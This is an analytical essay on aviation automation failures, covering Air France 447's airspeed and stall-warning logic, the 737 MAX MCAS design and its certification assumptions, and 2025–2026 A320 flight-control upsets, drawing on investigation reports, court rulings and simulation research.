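- The flight director's bars disappear when fewer than two speeds are valid, and return by themselves once two speeds agree for about a second. On this flight they came and went several times. For ten seconds they called for a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, and for nearly all of the 54-second stall warning they called for one of 1,400. The recorders cannot show whether the pilot was following them.
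- An arrow on the speed display predicts the speed ten seconds ahead. As the copilot's probe cleared, the computed speed jumped, and around the start of the long stall warning the arrow probably showed the aircraft accelerating when it was in fact slowing down.
- No display showed the angle of attack. In alternate law a marker on the speed scale normally shows where the stall warning will begin, but it disappears when the flight-control computers reject the speed data.

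One of the crew switched the right-hand display to the third air data computer, whose probe was still blocked. The right-hand probe had cleared no later than 41 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, so for some seconds the pilot flying probably saw a false airspeed when a correct one was available.

### Why the stall warning stopped

The first two stall warnings came within eight seconds of the autopilot disconnecting and lasted about a second or less. The BEA calculated that the second should have lasted about two seconds longer and that a third should have followed. The warning sounds at a much smaller angle of attack when the aircraft is flying fast. When ice made all three speeds read far too low, the computers raised the threshold to about 10 degrees and the warning stopped. The blocked probes therefore weakened the warning as well as removing the protection it was supposed to replace.

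The monitoring pilot saw that they were climbing and asked several times for a descent. The pilot flying lowered the nose, and the pitch was just above 6 degrees two seconds before the long stall warning began. When the warning sounded, he applied full thrust and pulled the nose up again. The horizontal tail then moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute and stayed there.

About 54 seconds later the warning stopped, with the aircraft deep in the stall. The computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, because the sensors need enough airflow to work and would otherwise set off false alarms. The measured speeds fell below that limit while the aircraft was still at 35,000 feet. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the angle decreased, the speeds became valid and the warning sounded again.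 The warning came back ten times, and the BEA found that two of those occasions coincided with a nose-up input by the pilot flying.

This logic probably made the stall much harder to diagnose, above all for the captain, who came back into the cockpit just before the warning stopped and found invalid speeds, a nose-up attitude and a rapid descent. The logic does not explain how the aircraft came to stall, because the warning had already sounded for almost a minute without the crew responding correctly. The BEA cites experiments in which people under heavy workload ignored alarms, especially rare or unreliable ones, and trusted what they saw over what they heard. These findings fit the situation in the cockpit, where the displays were suggesting a climb, but it is hard to know how far they apply to a warning this long.

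### Thirteen other crews

The BEA also studied thirteen cases in which A330s or A340s of five airlines lost reliable speed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected in every case, and in twelve the aircraft stayed in alternate law for the rest of the flight. Speed readings remained invalid for up to three minutes and 20 seconds, much longer than on Air France 447, and the stall warning sounded in nine cases. All thirteen aircraft stayed within their safe limits. Their height varied by only about 1,000 feet, apart from five deliberate descents that followed stall warnings.

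The fault looks easy to survive, and the thirteen crews survived it without diagnosing it well. Four failed to identify the problem as unreliable airspeed. The BEA found no sign that any of the thirteen had applied the procedure, even the part that pilots are supposed to know by heart. Two re-engaged an autopilot while two airspeed readings agreed but were both wrong. In a wider comparison of seventeen events, many crews thought the stall warning was inconsistent with the situation. Most crews kept the aircraft steady or descended until the ice cleared.

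In November 2003, both pilots of a TAM A330 pulled back when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go. The nose rose to 13 degrees and the angle of attack reached 10 degrees. But the crew pushed the nose down hard each time the stall warning sounded, and the aircraft's altitude varied by less than 600 feet. Pulling back as a first reaction was therefore not unique to the crew of Air France 447.

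These cases cannot give a precise recovery rate. The BEA could use only events with enough data and left out several others it knew about. Even if the thirteen were a fair sample, a perfect record would be compatible with a true recovery rate as low as about 75 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Even a higher rate could lead to an accident if the fault kept recurring.

### Poor flying, or a poor handover

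One interpretation attributes the accident to inadequate flying and training. The strongest evidence for it is that the aircraft in the simulation would have stayed close to its altitude without the pilot's inputs, and that the thirteen crews stayed close to theirs. The left-hand display also showed a correct speed for 15 seconds before the long stall warning began, and the warning then lasted almost a minute. Airbus took this view in court, stressing what it called the crew's erratic behaviour.

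The training records partly support this reading. All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the 2008–2009 training season, the pilot flying only four months before the accident, so they had some preparation. But both copilots had done their stall exercises on the smaller A320, where the stall warning often begins at an angle of attack chosen for low altitude, whatever the speed. On the A330 at cruising speed, the warning begins only about 1.5 degrees above the normal angle of attack. The conversion course taught only the differences between the two types. The BEA adds that pilots learn to fear flying too fast but never see it demonstrated. The crew could have read an arrow showing acceleration, or the vibration that comes with a stall, as a sign that they were flying too fast. The airline and its regulators are at least as responsible for such deficiencies as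 the two copilots.

On the other reading, the automation left the crew with a problem but without information that explained it. According to the BEA, designers can count on pilots to deal with a sudden fault only if the signs are noticeable and credible, the crew can identify the problem very quickly, the first actions are automatic, and nothing in the cockpit suggests doing something else. Air France 447 met few of these conditions after the first seconds. Mohrmann, who also led the fuel-leak experiment at NLR, describes crews and automation of this kind as "brittle", meaning that they perform very well in situations that someone has foreseen and badly in ambiguous ones. Mohrmann's paper blames both opaque systems and years of training pilots to comply with procedures. This is compatible with the laboratory evidence that people forget how to diagnose sooner than they forget how to fly,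 although no experiment can show that this happened to the crew of Air France 447.

The BEA's human-factors group asked whether a different crew would have done the same. Another crew would clearly have missed the right procedure too, since none of the thirteen other crews seems to have used it. That failure counts against the design and the training. But another crew probably would not have made long nose-up inputs during a continuous stall warning. The handover makes those inputs easier to understand, but most crews who received much the same handover did not respond that way. Still, if a system depends on every crew staying calm without knowing what has failed, occasionally a crew will not stay calm.

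French courts have also disagreed about the cause. In 2023 a lower court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody had proved these caused the crash. Prosecutors appealed, although they had asked for the charges to be dropped. In November 2025 they requested convictions, according to Bir's *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash* (2026). The appeal court convicted both companies on 21 May 2026. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that it held them "solely and entirely responsible", and that the presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the causal chain in which the pilots acted. The ruling goes further than the investigators, who included the pilots' inputs in their sequence of causes, but a safety investigation, unlike a criminal trial,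 does not assign blame. Both companies said they would appeal.

### What changed in probes, training and procedures

According to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026), Airbus had known of problems with this type of probe since at least 2002 but did not replace it until after the crash. Regulators later changed the rules for airspeed sensors and pilot training. Better probes reduce the number of failures, but they don't help a crew that still loses its airspeed readings.

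The BEA made 41 safety recommendations, which covered flight recorders, search and rescue, pilot training, simulators, the layout of cockpit information and the arrangements for relieving a captain. In one, which Draeger quotes, the BEA asked Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, to require practical exercises in recurrent training to check that pilots understand the mechanics of flight. The investigators thought that pilots who understood flight at high altitude could have seen how quickly their situation would deteriorate, even without a speed reading.

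The written procedure also had a weakness. Air France had divided Airbus's instructions into an emergency manoeuvre, for when false speed readings endangered the flight, and a longer procedure for when they did not. Pilots who judged that they were in no danger, and so skipped the manoeuvre, got no reminder to switch off the automatic systems. Rewriting the instructions could correct that, but the crew would still have to recognize the fault before using them. Later research, including an EASA-funded study of startle and surprise in 2018, has looked more closely at the moment when crews take over. Mohrmann argues that in 2026 crews are still brittle when a failure is ambiguous, and wants airlines to train pilots to question their assumptions and work out explanations as well as to follow procedures.

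## Boeing 737 MAX: automation that acted on a failed sensor

The automation on Air France 447 stopped flying the aircraft when the airspeed sensors failed, but when a different sensor failed on two Boeing 737 MAX flights, the automation kept operating and repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to the false reading. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. The day before the first crash, another Lion Air crew had the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely.

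### How MCAS moved the tail

Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) because the MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's final review of the aircraft (FAA, 2020), these engines make the control column feel lighter than US rules allow near a stall and in tight turns. MCAS pushed the nose down slightly so that the pilot had to pull harder.

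A 737 pilot has two ways to raise or lower the nose. The control column moves the elevators, hinged surfaces at the back of the horizontal stabilizer, or tailplane. Trimming tilts the whole stabilizer so that the pilot does not have to keep pulling or pushing the column. Pilots normally trim with switches on the control wheel, which run an electric motor, but they can also turn a trim wheel by hand. MCAS used the electric motor. If the stabilizer tilts far enough, the elevators alone can no longer hold the nose up.

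MCAS worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps fully up. It relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on either side of the nose. When the reading passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, which took just over nine seconds.

The pilots could stop or reverse this movement at any time with the trim switches, but releasing the switches also reset MCAS. If the angle-of-attack reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer again by a fixed amount from its current position. A correct reading would have dropped as the nose came down, ending the cycle, but a reading that was 20 degrees too high stayed above the threshold.

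On all three flights, the false reading also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and made the captain's airspeed and altitude displays disagree with the copilot's. Boeing had intended every MAX to have an alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors, but the alert worked only if the airline had chosen an optional gauge.

### Three crews with the same kind of fault

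*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, uses the preliminary accident investigations to describe all three flights.

| | Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the left sensor | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| Noticing | Countered the first movement, and after several more saw that the aircraft was trimming itself | Countered the first movement and more than 20 others | Partly countered the first movement |
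| Diagnosis | Traced the problem to the automatic trim | No recorded action that isolated the trim | Discussed the cutout switches after the second movement |
| Means to act | Cutout switches, then the trim wheel | Electric trim, which also reset MCAS | Cutout switches, but the trim wheel would not move |
| Acting in time | Yes | For several minutes, then no | Cut the trim while the nose was still too heavy |

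The cutout switches, on the console between the pilots, disconnect the trim motor. On the 28 October flight, the captain used them to disconnect the motor, then switched it back on. The problem returned almost at once, so he disconnected the motor again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. Switching the motor back on was risky, but it gave the crew good evidence of where the fault lay. They didn't need to know that a sensor was responsible, or even that MCAS existed.

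After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light for the control-feel system. The NTSB does not list the trim movements among the problems he reported. The crew had recovered the flight, but the fault remained in the aircraft. Indonesian investigators later found that a workshop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor during an earlier repair.

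On Lion Air 610, the first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed, so the crew were evidently trying to resolve the disagreement between their instruments. They also extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which disabled MCAS. They probably did not know this, since they then retracted the flaps and the automatic movements began again. Over the next six minutes MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered each movement, but not fully in the last few.

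To meet the time condition for recovery, the crew of Lion Air 610 had to counter each MCAS activation quickly, and they did so more than 20 times. They also had several minutes to find the cause, much longer than it takes to reach the two trim cutout switches. Perrow's tight coupling therefore describes each MCAS cycle better than it describes the whole flight. But the crew had to spend part of those minutes countering the trim while the stick shaker rattled and two sets of instruments disagreed, which probably left them little attention for diagnosis.

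Pilots had more information by the time of the Ethiopian flight. On 7 November 2018 the FAA had ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the symptoms and the response, which was to set the switches to cutout and leave them there. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches after only the second automatic movement, and the flight data suggest they used them shortly afterwards. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and the switches had disconnected the pilots' electric trim as well as MCAS. The crew had to hold the nose up by pulling on the column.

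With the electric trim motor off, the pilots could move the stabilizer only by turning the trim wheel by hand. *Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes* (Curran, Kennings and Shin, 2023) reports that the wheel takes about 18 turns to move the stabilizer by one degree, and that aerodynamic forces eventually kept the wheel from moving. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric nose-up inputs, which suggests that someone had switched the motor back on. MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later, and the nose dropped.

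The Ethiopian crew diagnosed more of the problem than the crew of Lion Air 610 did, but they still crashed. They would probably have had a better chance if they had used the electric trim for longer before switching it off. But that sequence is hard to work out in a few seconds, and separate switches for MCAS and the pilots' electric trim would have made it unnecessary.

The FAA had taken the safe landing of 28 October as a sign that an average crew, with no prior knowledge of the problem, could handle the failure using existing procedures. At that point one of two crews had recovered, which is compatible with a true recovery rate anywhere between about 1 and 99 per cent.

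### What Boeing assumed pilots would do

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. Manufacturers list the ways each aircraft function could fail in a functional hazard assessment, and classify the effects as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The class determines how strict the requirements are for the equipment, procedures and training. Boeing classified an unwanted maximum MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", meaning it might reduce the crew's control or increase their workload.

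That classification depended on the assumption that pilots would readily recognize the unwanted movement and could override it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the column and, if the movement continued, follow the runaway stabilizer procedure, part of which they were supposed to know from memory. Boeing told the NTSB that it had based these assumptions on FAA guidance and used them for all its models. Curran and colleagues give the expected response time as three seconds and note that FAA flight handbooks describe four-second reaction times as common.

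Boeing tested these assumptions with pilots in an engineering simulator by moving the stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots felt the column force change and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the failed sensor, so the pilots had no stick shaker warning and no conflicting speed or altitude readings. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, it repeated the pilot evaluation and kept the classification.

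The NTSB found that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing assumed, including the one that landed safely. On the Ethiopian flight, the first automatic movement lasted nine seconds, and the captain began to counter it with the electric trim about three seconds after it ended, or about 12 seconds after it began. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses. It compared this with the confusing fault messages on Air France 447.

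Three flights are too few to show how often other crews would have responded as Boeing expected, but the simulator test was flawed regardless of that number. Boeing had measured how pilots respond to a moving stabilizer alone, and applied the result to a sensor failure that moves the stabilizer while several alarms are active. Given the laboratory evidence on divided attention, such a test probably overestimates how quickly pilots would respond to the real failure.

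A 2002 study by the FAA and industry had already reported that there were no methods for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the agency to require manufacturers to consider all the alerts that could accompany a failure, to develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and then to add those methods to its rules. It also asked for standards for systems that would show crews which action mattered most.

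### How a single failure got through a single-failure rule

The US rule on flight controls, 14 CFR 25.671, required that an aircraft be able to continue safely to a landing, without exceptional piloting skill or strength, after any single failure in its control system. A companion rule, 25.672, requires that pilots be able to initially counter a failure of an automatic stabilizing system by switching it off or overriding it with the normal controls.

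These rules allow a manufacturer to count the pilots' response as part of the protection, even though they seem to forbid a design in which one broken sensor can crash an aircraft. The NTSB found that Boeing's assumptions were consistent with both rules. In effect, Boeing's analysis treated the pilots as a backup that would almost always work, although nobody had tested their response under the conditions in which it would be needed.

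Others think the original design broke the rules. *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, a document on a US Senate committee's website, lists six of the seven safety issues in the FAA's review as non-compliances. The FAA itself says that some of the stabilizer wiring did not meet a separate rule on keeping wires apart. Whether MCAS also broke 25.671 depends largely on how far the design could rely on pilots to respond as expected, and the engineering question depends on the same assumption.

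In December 2020 the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It directed the FAA to make manufacturers consider realistic pilot response times when assessing the safety of significant design changes. This is clearly better than assuming an immediate response. But manufacturers still have to determine what a realistic time is, and a simulator test that leaves out most of the alarms can produce a wrong estimate.

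The FAA's review of the MAX went further for this one aircraft. In a preliminary version, FAA (2020) called for crews to have the means to recognize and respond to unwanted stabilizer movement. It applied a stricter test, that safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carry out an emergency procedure, only to a rare computer fault. The final version, published in November 2020, applied that test to any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, which removes the need to estimate a response time, at least for the stabilizer.

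### The redesigned MCAS

The FAA had grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the Ethiopian crash, and lifted the ban in November 2020 once it had approved a new design. Boeing kept MCAS, because without it the aircraft would not meet the rules on column force, but changed it in three main ways:

- **Two sensors.** The flight-control computers now compare both angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS and a related trim function switch off for the rest of the flight. The errors on all three flights were far above this limit.
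- **One activation.** MCAS can act only once each time the angle of attack becomes high. Using the trim switches pauses it but no longer resets it, and the total movement cannot exceed 2.5 degrees. The angle of attack has to fall well below the threshold before MCAS can act again.
- **Limited authority.** The computers also track how far the stabilizer has moved since MCAS first acted. They disable MCAS before the stabilizer reaches a position where the control column alone could not keep the aircraft level.

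With the third change, a crew should survive even if the first two fail and nobody touches the trim or cutout switches. Boeing also added a monitor that compares the trim commands from the two flight-control computers and blocks a faulty command once they have disagreed for about a second in total. The alert for disagreement between the angle-of-attack sensors now works on every MAX.

MCAS can still run on a single sensor, but only when the computers detect an electrical failure in the other sensor's circuit and ignore that sensor. A second failure on the same flight could then activate MCAS wrongly, but the FAA considers this extremely improbable, and it would move the stabilizer only once.

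Pilots also received new training and revised checklists. One checklist now includes a note that flying more slowly makes the trim wheel easier to turn. The FAA had Boeing calculate the forces on the wheel, check those calculations in flight tests and measure how much force pilots could apply to a mock-up. The FAA concluded that the wheel met the rules up to the aircraft's maximum operating speed.

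### Simulated pilots and the limits of recovery

Curran and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of Michigan, studied how long a crew could delay responding and still recover the aircraft. They reconstructed both versions of MCAS from public information and ran them in JSBSim, an open-source flight simulator, with a scripted pilot. To check the set-up, they simulated 225 take-offs and 100 landings and compared a simulation of Lion Air 610 with the aircraft's recorded flight path.

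They then introduced false angle-of-attack readings during a simulated climb. Some readings jumped to a constant value, some had a constant error added and others drifted. In separate tests, the pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The researchers varied one quantity at a time, such as the size of the error or the pilot's delay, and searched for the point at which the aircraft became unrecoverable.

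Their model divides the pilot's response into the time to sense the problem and the time to correct it by turning the trim wheel:

*time to correct = degrees to undo × turns per degree ÷ turns per second*

Reversing a full MCAS movement of 2.5 degrees takes 45 turns of the trim wheel. In the model, the original MCAS can act every 11 seconds, so a pilot has to turn the wheel about 4.1 times a second to keep up. The scripted pilot turns it 3.5 times a second and falls further behind with every cycle.

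They ran the same tests on their own design, SA-MCAS, which estimates the angle of attack from other flight data by two methods and rejects any sensor reading that does not match the estimates. Unlike Boeing's new version, it can act more than once during a stall.

| Simulated limit | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS | SA-MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest pilot delay after a false reading | 2.8 seconds | No crash | No crash |
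| Smallest constant error that caused a crash, with a 5-second delay | 13.9° | No crash | No crash |
| Longest pilot delay in a stall with the nose raised to 50° | 5.6 seconds | 3.9 seconds | 5.6 seconds |
| Steepest nose angle recovered, with a 5-second delay | 51.5° | 46.3° | 51.5° |

The 2.8-second limit is a poor estimate of how long real crews had to respond. The Ethiopian captain took about 12 seconds to begin trimming, and his aircraft did not crash at once. The crew of Lion Air 610 countered more than 20 movements, whereas the scripted pilot, with a five-second delay, lost the aircraft after the third. The limit is shorter than the three seconds that certification allowed, but that does not prove that the original design asked too much of pilots.

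One reason is that the simulated pilot turns a wheel, the slowest remedy, while the real crews used electric trim, which is much less work. Another is that the model repeats the MCAS movement every 11 seconds for as long as the reading is high. According to the FAA, the real MCAS repeated the movement only after a pilot had used the electric trim switches, so it would not have done so for a pilot who used only the wheel.

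The model also leaves out the cutout switches. In the published version of the paper, Curran, Kennings and Shin (2024) write that the original design had no switch for cutting off MCAS. The NTSB and the FAA both describe such switches, and the crew of 28 October used them. This error affects the results. They report that even the quickest pilot response cannot save the aircraft if the false reading lasts long enough, but on 28 October it lasted for the whole flight and the crew landed safely.

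### Would final authority for pilots be a single point of failure?

Curran and colleagues draw a more general argument from these simulations. They claim that the original MCAS had permanent priority over the pilots, and that the redesign gave it to the pilots. In their view, either arrangement creates a single point of failure, because nothing corrects the side with priority when it is wrong. They want software to decide in each case whether to trust the pilot or the automation.

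The first half of this misdescribes the accidents. Pilots could always override the original MCAS with the trim switches and disconnect it with the cutout switches, so they formally had final authority. But they had no clear sign of what was wrong, and the Ethiopian crew also had no workable way to trim the aircraft once they had disconnected the trim motor. Taking authority away from pilots would not have solved either problem.

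The second half is partly right. A pilot can stall a flyable aircraft, as happened on Air France 447. The redesigned MCAS helps less in a stall than the original because it acts only once, and in the simulation the pilot loses about 1.7 seconds as a result. But the difference matters only once the simulated pilot has raised the nose to nearly 50 degrees. MCAS was also never the aircraft's main defence against a stall. The FAA and Boeing found in tests that the MAX's basic stall behaviour met the rules with or without MCAS.

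Calling a flight crew a "single point of failure" is also imprecise, because there are several safeguards against one pilot's mistake, though they are far from independent. A failed sensor could activate the original MCAS by itself, whereas a pilot's mistake causes a stall only if the other pilot fails to correct it and both disregard the stick shaker and the heavier control column.

Curran and colleagues make a better case about the sensors. A common-cause failure could give both vanes similar false readings, which a comparison would miss. Angle-of-attack sensors did fail together on Lufthansa flight 1829, an Airbus whose crew recovered. But the researchers go too far in claiming that SA-MCAS would never have this problem. Its estimates use other data from the same air-data units, which a common cause such as ice could also corrupt, and the stress tests put errors into only one of the two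 vanes. On the redesigned MAX, two matching false readings could still set off MCAS, but the limits on its movement should let the pilots fly level with the column alone.

SA-MCAS also leaves final authority with the pilots. If it cannot identify a reliable sensor reading, it takes no action and leaves control to the crew. The researchers would also let pilots switch it off if the algorithm went wrong, though they concede this may seem to contradict their original motivation.

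## Airbus A320 upsets of 2025 and 2026: failures over before a crew could act

Pilots of a 737 MAX can move the elevators through cables and the stabilizer with a hand-turned wheel. In an Airbus A320, computers sit between the pilot and almost every control surface, an arrangement called **fly-by-wire**. Moving the sidestick sends an electrical signal to the computers, which calculate how far each surface should move and command hydraulic actuators to move it. Two elevator and aileron computers, or ELACs, handle most pitch and roll control. One normally controls the elevators, and the other takes over if the first fails. The autopilot's commands pass through the same computers.

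If all the computers fail, the pilots can still use the rudder pedals and a trim wheel, which are mechanically linked to the tail, to keep the aircraft roughly level while they try to restore a computer. But the links only control hydraulic actuators, so this backup does not work without hydraulic pressure.

A computer failed on a JetBlue A320 on 30 October 2025, and an Air India A320 lost its hydraulics on 4 August 2026. Each upset lasted about ten seconds or less. Both aircraft landed safely, but 46 people were hurt.

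### Five seconds on JetBlue 1230

JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet in smooth air, with 124 people on board, when its nose dropped without any command from the pilots. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a BEA notice based on early US information, reports that the drop lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The drop probably happened while control was passing from one ELAC to the other. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to the American investigators' account reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive. The crew diverted to Tampa.

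An airliner can lose 100 feet in five seconds in an ordinary descent, so the injuries must have come from how suddenly the aircraft moved rather than how much height it lost.

AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes the airline's fault report, which identified the second ELAC as the cause and recorded that the autopilot stayed on. Visual Approach (2025), an aviation consultancy's newsletter, reported that the pilots took manual control, but Airbus, like the airline, reported that the autopilot remained engaged. The aircraft's own fault tolerance therefore produced the recovery, though not quickly enough to prevent people from falling.

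The pilots could have done little to help. Even if the JetBlue crew had responded within the three seconds expected of MAX pilots, an expectation that proved optimistic, they would have had only a second or two left to act. Moving the sidestick firmly would also have disconnected the autopilot, which was correcting the problem.

ELAC faults can last longer. NTSB Reports (1996) describes a flight out of Boston in June 1996 whose crew received the same message, a pitch fault in the second ELAC, about 600 feet above the ground. The nose dropped two or three degrees, the controls felt sluggish, and the stabilizer seemed to overcompensate throughout the approach. The crew flew with the fault and returned to Boston with nobody hurt. When the message appeared, they had so little height that losing 100 feet would have used up about a sixth of it.

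### The recall of 6,000 aircraft

On 28 November 2025, 29 days after the JetBlue upset, Airbus warned airlines about ELAC B computers running software version L104. Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) described the worst case as an uncommanded elevator movement that could exceed the strength of the aircraft's structure. That possibility explains why a 100-foot loss of height led to such a large recall. The same day, Europe's regulator, EASA, ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, but allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. The FAA also issued an emergency order, which it published as a formal rule in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026).

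The warning covered about 6,000 aircraft, Bloomberg reported (Kammel and Philip, 2025). The fix for newer aircraft was essentially to undo a recent software update, which took a few hours at most, while older ones needed different hardware (ch-aviation, 2025). By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting for the fix, according to *Single Event Upset*, an article from SIDC, a Belgian space-weather centre.

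Thousands of otherwise unconnected aircraft shared one weakness because they ran identical software. For the same reason, once engineers understood the weakness in one aircraft, they could remove it from nearly all of them within days. But people corrected this failure on the ground and over the course of a month, and the affected aircraft kept carrying passengers until it was fixed.

### Solar radiation, a cosmic ray or something else

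Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". It was referring to a **single event upset**, in which one high-energy particle strikes a chip and changes a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse. This does not damage the chip, so a later test may find nothing wrong.

*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains how a software update could make a computer more vulnerable to particles. Airliners do not use the radiation-hardened chips found in many satellites, because these are bigger, heavier and slower, and need more power. Their computers typically have error-correcting memory, but this doesn't protect data inside the processor. The main defence is a vote between several channels that do the same calculation. Software can add another defence. Daniels, a safety engineer, worked on the landing gear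 of the Airbus A380, whose software stored three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits reversed. If a particle corrupted one copy, the software could detect this and restore the value from another.

A software update can weaken either defence even if the hardware is unchanged. Daniels suspects that L104 introduced a function that the other channels did not cross-check and that lacked protection of this kind. He calls this a guess, and Airbus has not published enough detail to test it.

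The evidence is against the solar part of the explanation. SIDC found that no burst of solar protons was in progress on 30 October, and Visual Approach found, using data from the US weather agency NOAA, that the preceding days were also unusually quiet. SIDC considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system the most plausible trigger. Cosmic rays reach cruising altitude all the time, so this would not require unusual space weather.

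Visual Approach, which disclaims expertise in astrophysics, raises a further objection. A real solar storm struck between 11 and 13 November, while the affected aircraft were still flying with L104, and the newsletter reports no known upset during it. According to SIDC, radiation at flight altitudes rose to nearly ten times its normal level. However, the lack of a known upset is weaker evidence against particles than it looks. No other upset came to light in the 29 days between the JetBlue flight and the recall. If we assume from this that normal radiation causes about one upset a month across the fleet, a full day at ten times the normal level would cause about a third of one on average. A storm would then be more likely than not to pass without an upset, even if particles were to blame.

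Radiation may have played no part in it. According to SIDC, Airbus ran possible causes through a test simulator connected to real aircraft parts and ruled out everything except a single event upset. This reasoning works only if the true cause was on the list. The authorities have been more cautious than Airbus was in its press release. In a preliminary report published in January 2026, the American investigators mention a concern with the ELAC's software design as a "possible contributing factor", and EASA (2026) uses similar words about a malfunction of the computer. Daniels noted in May 2026 that the investigation was still open. The evidence for the vulnerability in L104 is stronger than the evidence for any particular account of what triggered it.

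### Three hydraulic systems lost on an Air India flight

Air India flight 2379 was carrying 145 people from Phuket to Delhi at 36,000 feet when its flight-control system detected the loss of all three hydraulic systems. The aircraft rose 372 feet, then fell to 292 feet below its assigned altitude. Twenty passengers and four cabin crew needed medical help, and four of the 24 had serious injuries. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published its first findings on 4 September 2026.

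Airbus had already sent Air India a private analysis of the flight recorder. Reuters reviewed the analysis, and The Standard (2026) published Reuters' account. The Free Press Journal's *Air India Phuket-Delhi Flight Scare* (2026) gave more detailed timings from the analysis. These timings differ slightly from those in the AAIB's *Preliminary Report* (2026).

| | Indian investigators | Airbus's analysis, from press reports |
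|---|---|---|
| Green system lost | 9:32:43 | 9:32:44 |
| Blue and yellow lost | 9:32:47 | 9:32:45 |
| Autopilot disconnects | 9:32:48 | No time reported |
| Stall warning, for two seconds | 9:32:51 | No time reported |
| Blue system returns | About 9:32:52 | 9:32:51 |
| Elevators and ailerons unusable | No duration given | About four seconds |
| Cause | None given | Undetermined, apparently hydraulic |

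The aircraft had no detected hydraulic pressure for about five seconds according to the investigators' times, and for six according to the newspaper's. The control surfaces may have kept working on leftover pressure for the extra second or so, or the reporters may have rounded the times badly.

ABP Live's *Air India Phuket-Delhi Flight Lost Pilot Control For 7 Seconds* describes Airbus's reconstruction of the sequence. When the green hydraulic system lost pressure, the controls that depended on it switched to their backups as designed. The other two systems then lost pressure too, leaving nothing to switch to. The airflow pushed the ailerons to an angle of about 13.5 degrees, which helped raise the nose. The pressure returned without any action by the crew.

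The A320's designers kept its three hydraulic systems well apart, with no shared fluid. A pump on the left engine normally pressurizes the green system, one on the right engine pressurizes yellow, and an electric pump pressurizes blue. Suppose each system fails by itself once in 1,000 flight hours, a figure invented for illustration. After green fails, the chance that both others independently fail within the next five seconds is about two in a trillion. A common cause is a far better explanation, but nobody has identified it.

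A simple leak is unlikely, because the pressure returned within seconds and the aircraft flew normally for almost an hour and a half afterward. The aircraft had left Phuket with one known defect, a faulty power transfer unit, as the rules allowed. This unit lets the green and yellow hydraulic systems pressurize each other without exchanging fluid. The defect might have mattered when green failed alone, but the unit isn't connected to blue and can't help when green and yellow have both lost pressure.

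The pressure measurements may instead have been wrong. Each hydraulic system has a sensor that measures pressure and two switches that signal its loss. The Free Press Journal reported possible problems with the switches, and Airbus asked the airline to test them. If false signals were responsible, the computers may have stopped controlling surfaces they could still have moved. However, Asianet Newsable's *Hydraulic failure caused Air India A320's 300-foot drop* (2026) reported that Airbus thought the aircraft had behaved as it would after a real loss of pressure and saw no fault in the flight-control computers. False signals would also need a common cause, since all three systems seemed to fail together.

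The Indian investigators have taken parts and fluid samples for testing. Hindustan Times' *Hydraulics fail in seconds, no route diversion* (2026) complained that they had explained neither the failure nor the recovery, which is fair, though a month is a short time for such an investigation. The investigators' only recommendation so far concerns drug use among pilots, after the captain's "non-negative" result in a confirmatory test. The result is serious, but it can't explain why the hydraulics failed.

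Airbus says the copilot, who was flying, pushed the sidestick fully forward while the nose was rising, but the control surfaces did not respond. If the investigators' times are right, the copilot did this within about four seconds of the autopilot disconnecting, which does not seem slow. In terms of the four steps of recovery, the copilot noticed the movement and tried to correct it but had no means to act, so a faster reaction would not have changed the result.

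### When the computers believe a false reading

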